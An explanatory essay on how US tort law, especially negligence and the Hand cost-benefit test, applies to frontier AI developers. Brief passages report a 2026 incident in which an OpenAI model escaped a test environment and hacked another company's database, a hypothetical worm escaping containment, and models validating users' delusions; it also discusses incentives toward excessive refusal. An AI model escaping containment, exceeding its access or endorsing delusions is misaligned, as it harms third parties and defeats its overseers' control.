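# Tort Liability for Frontier AI Harms and How Courts Set the Standard of Care

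## Tort law and the makers of frontier AI

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury and recover money for it. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as a careless car crash or a botched operation. In the United States, tort law applies to a new technology from the day it appears, because it does not depend on a statute that names the technology. Frontier developers are the handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Congress has set no general safety standard for those models, so when one of them injures someone, the main legal question is usually whether its developer took reasonable care, which a court decides after the injury.

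### How a tort suit works

The injured person, or the family of someone who died, is the plaintiff, and the company they sue is the defendant. CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law*, a law-school textbook chapter, explains that private parties bring these suits, and that a driver who causes a serious crash may face criminal prosecution as well as a civil claim. Plaintiffs' lawyers often work for a share of the award, commonly around a third, which makes small injuries hard to litigate.

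Many of the suits now pending against AI companies are not tort suits. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day in October 2026, and private plaintiffs filed five complaints that same week, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Attorneys general sue on behalf of their states. Advocacy groups can sometimes sue too. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups seek a court order against five AI companies under a California business statute. A tort plaintiff, by contrast, has a personal injury and usually wants damages for it.

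The judge decides questions of law and which claims the jury will hear. Early on, the defendant will usually ask the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiff would have no legal claim even if every alleged fact were true. In California this request is called a demurrer. Once the two sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses, the judge can still end the case if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. The jury decides what happened, whether the defendant was careless, whether the carelessness caused the injury and how much money is due. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that juries typically give a single general verdict, so in practice they decide carelessness and causation together.

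### The elements of negligence

Negligence is the tort of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. A plaintiff must ordinarily prove a duty, a breach of that duty, an injury, and a causal link between the breach and the injury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). A Florida pastor's suit against OpenAI is a simple example. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, the pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, and that he therefore put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

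Duty is probably the easiest element for a plaintiff to establish. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe a general duty to avoid carelessly harming other people's bodies or property, which a company owes to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. A person who asks a chatbot about symptoms and acts on the answer is well within that group. Judges sometimes make exceptions for policy reasons. For example, if a roadside advertisement distracts a driver, who then hits a pedestrian, the judge decides whether the advertiser owed the pedestrian a duty.

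Breach is harder to prove, because a wrong answer from ChatGPT does not by itself show that OpenAI was careless. The pastor would have to identify a precaution that a reasonably careful developer would have taken and OpenAI did not, such as testing how the model responds to people who describe dangerous symptoms. Courts have several ways of deciding what such a developer would have done, including weighing the burden of a precaution against the risk it removes. The evidence will mostly be in the company's own files, and obtaining it is expensive. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", under which a plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could reach the jury without further proof of carelessness. Courts already allow a similar inference in some ordinary accidents.

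Causation has two parts. The first is factual cause, which requires the pastor to show that he would have avoided the injury but for the breach. To do so, he must show that he would have sought care sooner and that earlier care would have prevented the injury. The second is proximate cause, which limits liability to injuries that follow closely enough from the breach, typically those the defendant could reasonably have anticipated.

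The pastor must also show that OpenAI's *carelessness*, and not merely its model, caused the injury. If OpenAI's fault was a skipped test, he has to show that the test would have changed something, perhaps because OpenAI would have found the flaw and fixed it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued that the opacity of AI models makes this so hard to prove that developers should pay for harm regardless of fault. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the proof of causation where it would otherwise defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 federal appeals case, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused the accident. Ramakrishnan seems right about what courts generally do, but we can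 only guess how far they will extend the same leniency to a missing safety evaluation.

The pastor should easily prove the last element, injury, because an embolism is plainly a bodily injury. His claim would be much weaker if the same chatbot had instead talked him out of his savings, because negligence law compensates purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer carelessly builds a sales agent that defrauds a customer, and the customer may recover nothing under existing negligence rules. If the pastor wins, he can recover compensatory damages for his medical costs and pain, and punitive damages only if OpenAI's conduct was especially bad.

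### Where the rules come from

Tort law is mostly common law, which judges make by deciding cases and giving reasons that later judges apply. It is also mostly state law, so there are about fifty broadly similar versions that differ in detail. Legislatures can change any of these rules by statute, and sometimes do.

When a state's highest court decides a point of tort law, its decision is binding precedent, which every lower court in that state must follow. A trial judge's ruling binds only the parties. A decision from another state is persuasive authority, meaning that a court may adopt or reject its reasoning. For instance, a Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the Lyft ride-hailing app is a product, but California judges can cite that opinion and still reach the opposite conclusion. Federal judges hear many tort suits between citizens of different states, but they apply state law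 to these questions, and their interpretation of it does not bind the state's own courts.

Judges facing a new question often turn to a Restatement, a summary of common-law rules published by the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors. Where courts disagree, the ALI sometimes chooses the rule it thinks best. A Restatement is not binding in itself, but a passage becomes law in a state once the state's high court adopts it. Lawyers routinely quote Restatements even where courts have not adopted them. Two volumes of the third series on torts matter most here, one on products liability (1998) and one on physical and emotional harm (2010). Both predate today's AI chatbots, and the ALI has since begun a project on civil liability for AI.

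### Negligence, products liability and strict liability

Negligence is liability for conduct, so the pastor's case depends on what OpenAI's people did or failed to do. If they took reasonable care, he loses, however bad the advice was. Negligence covers nearly any risky activity, whether or not the defendant sold anything.

Under products liability, someone injured by a defective product can recover from its commercial seller without proving that the seller was careless. The defect may be a flaw in manufacturing or design, or a missing warning. In California, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, once the plaintiff shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the seller must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that the field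 is a mixture and that some of its tests come close to negligence, although lawyers often call all of it "strict".

Under true strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Apart from parts of products liability, this rule mainly covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, and how useful and common the activity is. Frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, since few firms do it and the potential harm is great. But courts are reluctant to recognize new abnormally dangerous activities, and they typically do not apply this rule to a maker once the dangerous object has left its possession.

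### Is a model a product or a service?

Products liability applies only if there is a product. The ALI's 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption, which excludes services. The definition can also include intangible things, such as software or electricity, if they are distributed and used in much the same way as physical goods. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes how California judges have divided over whether social media apps are products. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the judge held that the platforms were services, partly because they are intangible and partly because everyone uses them differently, and dismissed the product claims. The jury heard only the negligence theory, and in March 2026 it found Meta and YouTube negligent. Another California judge, in a case about drug sales through Snapchat, called the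 choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims proceed. The federal judge handling the parallel national litigation examined the apps feature by feature.

A chatbot does not fit neatly into the category of product or service. It resembles a product because the same software serves millions of strangers, with no human professional exercising judgment over each answer. Yet it writes each answer for one user, which is closer to what a service provider does than anything in a social media feed is. The first federal trial judge to face the question for such a chatbot, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, treated it as a product. OpenAI has argued to a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be a product at all, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved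 the matter for software. Plaintiffs are still suing on product theories, and in February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve such cases against OpenAI, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports.

### Who can be careless, and when

An AI injury may involve up to three parties: the developer, who trains the model; the deployer, who builds it into a service for others; and the user, who types the request. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, but if a clinic built a symptom checker on OpenAI's model, the clinic would be the deployer, with its own duty of care. Users can also be wrongdoers. The Florida suits just mentioned arose from a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025, and OpenAI argues that it is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information. Van der Merwe and colleagues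 write that courts now tend to let a third party's misuse cut off a defendant's liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it, though some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse.

The developer has the most opportunities to be careless, starting in training. A modern model consists of a vast array of numbers, called weights. An automated process adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well, and further training then shapes how it behaves. Engineers choose the data, the goals and the standing instructions, though they do not write the model's behavior line by line. They could, for example, push a model so hard toward pleasing its users that it endorses their delusions.

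Because nobody designs a model's behavior directly, developers rely on evaluations to learn what it can do and what it tends to do. They can test too little, or test in an environment that fails to contain the model. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues imagined researchers who prompt a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages machines worldwide. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's database. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs allege that hundreds of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) took part, and that OpenAI noticed only days later.

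The developer must also protect the model's weights from theft, since anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove its safeguards. In a loosely analogous case in 2008, Florida's highest court recognized that those who hold anthrax have a duty to guard against its theft and criminal misuse. Internal use also carries risks. Companies run their most powerful models in-house, mainly to speed up their own research, but an unreleased model may still interact with outsiders. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer using such a model to sell subscriptions on message boards, where it validates a stranger's delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks the brother.

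The developer then chooses how to release the model. It can offer access through a website or a programming interface and keep the weights to itself, or it can post the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo. A middle option is to give access only to selected parties, but this can be careless if the developer fails to check whom it is trusting. A developer that keeps access closed still has responsibilities after release, because it can watch for suspicious use, suspend accounts and correct the model. A human reviewer who ignores an obvious warning sign may be negligent even if nothing is wrong with the model's design.

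Products liability would miss much of this even if every court agreed that models are products, because it covers only things that someone has sold or otherwise distributed. It doesn't cover stolen weights or purely internal systems. It can also direct a jury to the wrong question. If the complaint is that the developer tested too little, asking about "an alternative design" addresses that only indirectly. Catherine Sharkey, a leading advocate of products liability for AI, answers that plaintiffs can cite choices about testing and training data to support a product claim. Ramakrishnan agrees, but thinks the product framework will sometimes distort how much those choices matter.

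Ramakrishnan concludes that, under existing law, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that *clearly* applies to AI developers. Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence is the best foundation for AI liability, a view many scholars reject, but the claim about current law does not depend on it. The *K.G.M.* trial fits that claim well, since the product theories were no longer part of the case when it reached a verdict on negligence. The rulings on Lyft and Character Technologies suggest that the law may change. If a state's highest court held that a chatbot is a product, developers would face products liability throughout that state, though still only for models they had sold or distributed.

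## How courts decide what reasonable care requires

Negligence is the kind of tort liability that most clearly applies to frontier developers, so their liability depends heavily on what counts as reasonable care. By default, the common law defines reasonable care as what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the same circumstances. Judges and scholars have tried to make this vague standard more precise, mostly by weighing the size of a risk against the burden of reducing it.

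### The reasonable person

Jurors compare what the defendant did with what an imaginary reasonable person would have done, so a defendant who honestly tried to be careful can still be negligent. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that the standard concerns how people should behave, which may differ from how they usually behave. A newly licensed teenager has to drive as carefully as everyone else. Likewise, an unpaid hobbyist who trains a model has to know what a reasonably prudent AI modeler would know, and could not avoid liability by claiming not to know a commonly used technique. But Choi thinks the reasonable modeler does not have to adopt cutting-edge research, especially if it is not yet well established in practice.

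The standard also depends on what people in the defendant's position know and can do. In Choi's example, a jury might expect an AI modeler to have the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning, but compare an analyst who cleans training data only to a high school or college graduate. Section 12 of the Restatement volume on physical and emotional harm likewise treats above-average skill or knowledge as a circumstance the jury should consider. This probably raises the standard for frontier developers, which employ many of the field's leading specialists. For example, a company that invented a safety technique could hardly claim to be unfamiliar with it, even if the technique might still be cutting-edge research to a small startup.

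Choi warns that the standard works less well where experts disagree about good practice. People have tried for decades to define "reasonable" software development without success, and there is little evidence that any one approach is safer than the others. AI developers may find it easier to agree, because they are a fairly small community using similar methods. Where they do agree, their custom is evidence of reasonable care but not proof of it, because a whole industry can be careless.

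### Likelihood, severity and burden

Courts can start with Section 3 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, in the same volume. It defines negligence as a failure to exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances. Its three "primary" factors are how likely the conduct was to cause harm, how severe the harm might be, and how burdensome it would have been to eliminate or reduce the risk, though the word "primary" leaves room for others. The official comments call this a cost-benefit test and add that someone can be negligent for failing to prevent even an unlikely harm if it would be severe and the precaution is not too burdensome.

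The three factors come from a series of opinions by the federal judge Learned Hand. The best known is *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Two men from the tug *Carroll* came aboard to adjust her lines so that the tug could reach another barge nearby. They did it badly, and the *Anna C* broke loose with five other barges and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in her hull. The bargee (the employee who looked after her) had left the evening before, so nobody knew she was leaking, and she sank even though two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat.

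The barge's owner, Conners Marine, wanted compensation from the companies behind the tug. They replied that Conners had been careless with its own barge and should bear part of the loss. Hand reviewed a century of cases about absent bargees and found no general rule. He concluded that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

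B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He observed that the danger is greater in a storm, or in a crowded harbor where tugs are constantly moving barges. He also wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", so a bargee must be able to go ashore at times. But this bargee had been away for twenty-one hours without an excuse, during the short days of January and at the height of wartime traffic. The court held that Conners should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and did not decide whether the same was required at night. Conners therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking. It recovered in full for the collision damage, since a bargee could not have prevented the collision.

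### One precaution at a time

Read literally, Hand's formula compares the cost of a precaution with the entire risk, which makes sense only if the precaution would eliminate that risk. Few precautions do, so Section 3 refers to precautions that "eliminate or reduce" a risk. In practice, as Perry (2023) describes in *Harmful Precautions*, the plaintiff names a precaution the defendant could have taken, and the court compares what happened with what would have happened had the defendant taken it. The court then decides whether that precaution would have been worth its cost.

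Suppose a developer's model has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $10 billion harm, perhaps by helping someone carry out a cyberattack. The expected loss is 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million a year. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year would cut the chance to 0.2% and the expected loss to $20 million. The safeguard avoids $30 million of expected loss for $20 million, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent.

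Now suppose that the safeguard cuts the chance only to 0.4%. It still costs $20 million but avoids just $10 million of expected loss, so leaving it out is reasonable. A court that compared the $20 million with the whole $50 million risk would wrongly conclude that leaving it out was unreasonable.

Alternatively, suppose the safeguard works as well as in the original case but also blocks many harmless requests, so users lose $15 million a year in benefits. If the court counts those lost benefits, the total burden is $35 million. This is more than the $30 million of expected loss avoided, so leaving out the safeguard is again reasonable.

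The same reasoning applies when a developer could choose a stronger version of a precaution. Suppose a stronger version of the original safeguard costs $35 million and cuts the chance of harm to 0.1%. It costs $15 million more than the $20 million version but avoids only $10 million more in expected loss. A reasonable developer would therefore choose the cheaper version, even though the stronger one would avoid $40 million of expected loss compared with doing nothing. Perry makes this point with smaller figures, and economists of law have long argued that courts should compare each additional step in this way. The Restatement's drafters report that courts do not normally do so. They judge the precaution that the plaintiff has chosen, which gives a plaintiff's lawyer some reason to choose a modest one.

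### Unknown probabilities and enormous losses

The 0.5% figure in the example is uncertain. An event with that yearly chance happens about once in two hundred years, and frontier models have existed for only a few. A developer therefore can't confirm the figure by counting accidents and has to estimate it from evaluations and expert judgment. The safeguard's effect is just as uncertain. Its benefit equals its cost if it lowers the yearly chance by 0.2 percentage points, and two honest experts could easily differ by more than that in their estimates of the reduction.

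Courts have handled similar uncertainty before, with little calculation. Perry describes a 2008 case in which a Staten Island ferry hit a pier after its only pilot lost awareness, killing and injuring many passengers. The court thought that such a crash was very unlikely but would be devastating, and that keeping a second person near the pilothouse would have cost the owner fairly little. It still found the risk hard to weigh against the cost of the precaution, so it looked to the relevant regulations and concluded that the owner was negligent. In a 2018 case, an oil tanker struck an abandoned anchor in the Delaware River, and the court considered whether the wharf's operator should have scanned the riverbed with sonar. The court had doubts, partly because it was unclear whether a scan would have found the anchor. A developer accused of skipping a safety evaluation could similarly argue that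 the evaluation might not have found the problem.

Very large losses create a different difficulty. If the harm in the example were $1 trillion, the $20 million safeguard would be worth buying even if it lowered the yearly chance by only 0.002 percentage points. Nearly any affordable safeguard with some effect would then be mandatory, and the dispute would shift to whether the catastrophe was a realistic possibility at all. (Since no developer could pay damages on that scale, the threat of a lawsuit may not be enough to make it meet the standard.)

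### What a developer should have known

The Restatement limits such speculation with the word "foreseeable". Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, points out that Section 3 attaches the word to both likelihood and severity, two of Hand's three variables. The test is how the risk would have looked to a reasonable person at the time, even if it later proved larger or smaller.

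The defendant need not have foreseen the risk if a reasonable person would have, and reasonable care sometimes includes investigating what the risks are. This matters for AI because much of what is known about a model's dangers comes from its developer's own tests. If ignorance were a defense, a developer could reduce its liability by testing less. Ramakrishnan worries that the prospect of lawsuits already discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A duty to investigate gives them a reason to look for those risks.

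How much a developer should foresee is debatable. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that public warnings from AI experts, and the companies' own acknowledgment that their models could be seriously misused, will help plaintiffs show that the misuse was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan emphasizes how many uses a general-purpose model has. The developer of a model that only diagnoses diseases can guard against a short list of problems, but a frontier model might teach a novice to code so well that he later hacks into a cryptocurrency wallet. It would be hard to call that developer careless for teaching coding well.

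These positions are compatible, because a type of harm can be foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted the details. Choi writes that the precise manner of an injury does not matter as long as the developer should have foreseen its general nature. On that view, a developer whose model behaves erratically cannot defend itself by saying it did not expect the particular misbehavior. But a court has to decide how broadly to describe the "general nature" of a harm, and van der Merwe and colleagues observe that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable simply because liability seems unfair to them.

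Under the Restatement's rule on proximate cause, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. In a standard example that Zipursky discusses, a father gives his child a loaded gun, and she drops it on someone's foot. The father was careless because the gun might go off. The crushed foot did not result from that risk, so he is not liable for it. Similarly, failing to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks would not, by itself, make a developer liable for the model's bad medical advice.

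Courts also disagree about who should decide whether a harm was foreseeable. The Restatement treats foreseeability as part of breach, and so normally as a question for the jury. Some judges instead rule that there was no duty if the harm was unforeseeable, which lets them end a case without a jury. The Restatement rejects this practice, and Steenson (2023) identifies Arizona, New Mexico, Iowa and Nebraska as states where courts have adopted its approach. A developer sued in one of these states would find it harder to get a misuse case dismissed early by arguing that the misuse was unforeseeable.

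### Benefits to people outside the case

The example came out differently once the court counted $15 million of lost benefits to users. A real court might not count them. Perry finds that most courts consider only the burden a precaution would have placed on the *defendant*. In *Crane v. Smith* (1943), a three-year-old put her finger into a coffee grinder that a shop had left in the aisle. The California Supreme Court considered how much moving the machine would have interfered with the owner's affairs, but not whether keeping it behind the counter would have been awkward or dangerous for employees.

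Perry thinks this is a mistake, because it can push defendants into precautions that do more harm than good. In one of Perry's examples, a bus driver could make pedestrians safer by slowing down, but the passengers are doctors on their way to a hospital. A few courts have taken such effects into account. In 1975 Pennsylvania's highest court said that a jury could decide against requiring seatbelts in taxis if they would mean higher fares or fewer cabs. In 1998 Louisiana's highest court considered whether giving pedestrians longer to cross a highway would cause more collisions between cars. The Restatement is inconsistent, because its main comment on Section 3 counts advantages that "the actor or others" gain when the actor skips a precaution, but a comment on another section mentions only the actor's own burden.

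On the narrow view, the burden in the example stays at $20 million, so the developer is negligent after all. Part of the $15 million might still count, since frustrated users may cancel their subscriptions and the developer bears the lost revenue. However, many of a model's benefits never reach its developer as revenue. If a filter on dangerous biology questions also blocks a vaccine researcher's questions, most of the loss may fall on patients who have never used the model.

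This matters for Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence, which rests partly on the claim that negligence counts benefits to outsiders. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer for self-harm, it would have good reason to make the model refuse too often. Having to pay only when its decision was unjustified would bring its interests closer to the public's. This is a persuasive reason for courts to count such benefits, but if Perry is right about what most courts do now, negligence law does not yet reliably count them.

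Courts are more willing to consider the public's interests when the proposed precaution is to give up an activity entirely, and some then weigh the risk against the social utility of the whole activity. If a plaintiff argues that a company should never have released a model, the company may therefore respond with evidence about everyone the model has helped. The plaintiff may be able to keep that evidence out by objecting only to a missing filter. The plaintiff can also count the protection a safeguard would have given other people, because the relevant risk under the Restatement is the overall foreseeable risk that the defendant created.

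### How far juries really calculate

Jurors rarely do this arithmetic. Standard jury instructions leave out Hand's formula and tell jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. Jurors may well think about costs and risks, but they don't have to assign numbers to them. Experiments also suggest that knowing a harm occurred makes people overestimate how likely it was.

Wright (2003) goes further in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, arguing that the cost-benefit test is largely an academic invention. He found that courts rarely mention the formula outside Louisiana and the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago. Zipursky adds in *Sleight of Hand* that Hand warned readers not to expect precision from the formula. He credits its fame to Richard Posner, a leading scholar of law and economics who became a Seventh Circuit judge. Perry considers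 these criticisms exaggerated. He cites decisions from many states that weigh the same three factors, often without naming Hand, and notes that the Restatement has since adopted them.

Both sides seem partly right. Judges do reason with the Hand formula, especially when they must explain a decision in writing. *Carroll Towing* and the ferry and tanker cases all arose under maritime law, where judges usually decide the facts without a jury. A judge may also use the formula to decide whether a case should reach a jury. A frontier developer would probably benefit most from using the formula before anything goes wrong, to decide which safeguards to adopt and to record why it rejected the others. That record will not guarantee a favorable verdict, and a jury may dislike seeing a price put on people's safety.

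### Objections to weighing costs and benefits

Many philosophers of law think the cost-benefit test is unfair. They argue that a company wrongs strangers if it exposes them to a serious risk for its own profit, even if the risk would have been expensive to remove. One reply is that the test treats everyone equally, because a person who refuses to spend $20 million to spare others a $30 million expected loss is valuing their own interests above other people's. The legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib at first accepted a version of this reply but later abandoned it.

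Perry concedes that the test cannot rest on fairness between two parties, and defends it as a way to prevent wasteful accidents. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it negligently causes will buy the $20 million safeguard to avoid $30 million in expected damages. This assumes that the developer knows the risks and that courts reliably enforce the rule, which is optimistic for a new technology. Ramakrishnan thinks justice between the parties is central to tort law, but suggests it may matter less when the danger is something like a biological catastrophe, because preventing enormous harm then outweighs most other concerns.

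Courts can often decide cases without settling whether tort law aims at deterrence or at justice. In *Of Immanence and Lizard Lips* (2022), scholars who helped draft the Third Restatement argue that theories about the purpose of tort law are of little use for everyday questions, such as whether children should be able to sue their parents.

Critics also doubt that the test measures losses properly. In a 1987 case, a man entered a woman's hotel room through an unlocked door and assaulted her, and Posner used Hand's formula in refusing to hold the hotel liable. *McCarty v. Pheasant Run, Inc.* (2020), a book chapter about the case, includes an alternative dissent by Hannah Brenner Johnson, who objects that courts often undervalue what victims of sexual violence lose. Courts could make the same mistake when a chatbot contributes to a suicide, since medical bills and lost wages are only a small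 part of what the family has lost. Section 3 helps somewhat because it does not require courts to express severity in dollars, but jurors must still judge how much weight such a loss deserves.

Finally, *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* criticizes the test for leaving victims uncompensated when reasonable risks cause harm. In the original example, a 0.2% yearly chance of disaster remains even after the developer installs the safeguard. If the disaster then happens, the developer is not negligent and owes the victims nothing. Strict liability would make the developer pay. Ramakrishnan answers that developers would then pay for all the harm their models do but collect only part of the benefit, so they would hold back useful capabilities. Supporters of strict liability propose government subsidies to make up the difference. But a general subsidy would not change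 a developer's reasons for blocking a particular kind of answer, and Ramakrishnan doubts any legislature will soon create subsidies precise enough to do so.

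## Industry custom and professional norms

Weighing costs against risks is hard for an unfamiliar technology, so lawyers often rely on more concrete evidence, such as what other firms in the industry do. In most fields this custom is only evidence of reasonable care. Traditionally, though, doctors' customs largely defined the care they owed. Frontier developers will probably face the ordinary rule, although some scholars want the law to treat AI engineers more like doctors.

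### Tugs without working radios

Learned Hand wrote the leading opinion, *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), for the Second Circuit fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*. In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight on March 8, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. Before noon the next day the wind had risen to a gale, and one barge from each tow later sank off New Jersey. The owners of the barges and the coal argued that the tugs should have stopped at the breakwater.

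Four other tows had taken shelter there that afternoon, and at least three of their masters had received a weather forecast by radio. The evening forecast was worse. The crews of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* missed it because their personal radios were not working. The tugs' owner had neither supplied the radios nor checked them.

The part of the opinion about radios, which Whitney, in *The T.J. Hooper*, reproduces for an economics course, is short. Hand observed that a suitable radio was cheap, fairly reliable if maintained, and a great protection to the barges. Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, and the others relied on their crews. Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts therefore have the final say, and some precautions are so important that a company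 must take them even if nobody else does. The court held the tugs liable. (The trial judge had made each tug pay only half the loss of its barge, because the barges were also unfit for the voyage.)

Lawyers usually cite *The T.J. Hooper* to show that an entire industry can be negligent, but Judge Learned Hand did not need that principle to decide the case. Some tugs had radios and some did not, so there was no custom to reject. He reasoned that if some operators thought a radio necessary, "they were right, and the others too slack". This narrower reasoning may be more useful in AI cases, because frontier developers often take different precautions.

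### What custom proves

The modern rule appears in section 13 of the Restatement volume on physical and emotional harm. Complying with custom is evidence that the defendant was not negligent, but it "does not preclude a finding of negligence" (quoted in *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, part of an H2O online casebook). Departing from custom in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence but does not prove it. Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, too, following industry custom is evidence of ordinary care but is not conclusive (NMOneSource).

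Custom is persuasive because if most firms already take a precaution, the defendant will struggle to argue that it was unknown or impractical. When no firm takes it, the plaintiff has to explain why so many people who know the business are wrong. That is easier to explain when the people at risk are strangers, since firms have less commercial reason to protect them than to protect their own customers. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, may never have used the model involved.

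### The medical exception

A patient who sues a doctor has traditionally had to show that the doctor departed from what other doctors customarily do. The jury may not decide that the custom itself is unreasonable. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters 2024) cites a Wisconsin case in which the state's highest court upheld a decision that customary care is sufficient even if nobody has scientifically tested it.

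In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington refused to defer in this way. Barbara Helling had consulted two eye specialists for years, mainly about her contact lenses. One of them first tested the pressure in her eyes in 1968, when she was 32, and found that she had glaucoma. By then she had lost almost all her peripheral vision. The jury found for the doctors after experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease.

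The state's highest court reversed that verdict and quoted *The T.J. Hooper*. It held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, leaving only the amount of damages for a new trial. The judges emphasized that the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and that interpreting it required no judgment.

The Helling court did not calculate what routine testing would cost. If each test cost $10, testing 25,000 patients once would cost $250,000 and find about one case of glaucoma. Repeated tests would cost more. That may well be a reasonable price for saving someone's sight, but it is much harder to justify than spending $10 to test Helling alone. Three of the nine justices agreed with the result but thought it illogical to call the doctors careless when they had followed their profession's standards. They considered the ruling close to strict liability.

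A developer accused of skipping a safety evaluation could try to distinguish *Helling*. Evaluations of frontier models are usually harder to interpret than a pressure test, and a developer who finds a problem may not know how to fix it. But the case helps plaintiffs when the missing check was cheap and its result would have been clear.

Custom has since lost some of its power even in medicine. By 2000, according to Peters, courts in roughly 40 percent of states had adopted the language of reasonable care. Peters supports the change, partly because doctors can take as long as a decade to adopt practices that everyone agrees are better. In 2024 the American Law Institute finalized a new Restatement on medical malpractice. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, the Restatement allows custom to inform the standard of care but not to determine it. The draft that Peters discusses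 bases the standard on what similar medical providers regard as competent, which may differ from what they usually do.

### Why courts defer to doctors

Courts have given two main reasons for deferring to doctors. The first is that jurors don't know enough about medicine to reject a practice that most doctors follow. The second is that doctors will put their patients' interests ahead of their own income. In *Rossell v. Volkswagen of America* (1985), Arizona's highest court relied on the second reason to explain why doctors, unlike automotive engineers, can set their own standard of care.

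Peters doubts both reasons. Doctors who own a laboratory or X-ray facility order far more tests than those who do not, so money does seem to influence them. Jurors also tend to favor doctors, who win about half the jury trials that independent medical experts think they should lose and 70 to 80 percent of those the experts consider toss-ups. Jurors' sympathy may not extend to frontier developers, since the studies concern doctors and the public is often skeptical of patients who sue doctors.

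Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, offers another explanation, based on the nature of the work. Choi argues that courts should defer to an occupation if it meets three conditions: its practitioners must rely on judgment because the science is uncertain, bad outcomes are therefore common even when they are competent, and society needs the service anyway. In surgery, for example, some patients will die even under a competent surgeon, and jurors who blamed the surgeon for every death could make surgery hard to obtain.

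On this theory, courts can defer to an occupation without trusting it. Choi writes that doctors and lawyers had little prestige when courts first deferred to them, but Peters writes that doctors gained this privilege as their social status rose. Choi also notes that courts have stopped deferring to architects and engineers in some cases, although states license both occupations. Whichever account of the history is right, a license is probably not enough to earn deference.

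### Custom among a handful of developers

Frontier developers currently look more like a carmaker like Volkswagen than like doctors, because they compete for profit and their engineers do not need licenses. A court applying the ordinary rule would first have to decide whether the industry has a custom, which is difficult in such a small industry. Ramakrishnan lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as examples of the companies that dominate frontier development. If these five were the whole industry, a single company could create or end a majority practice by changing its policy.

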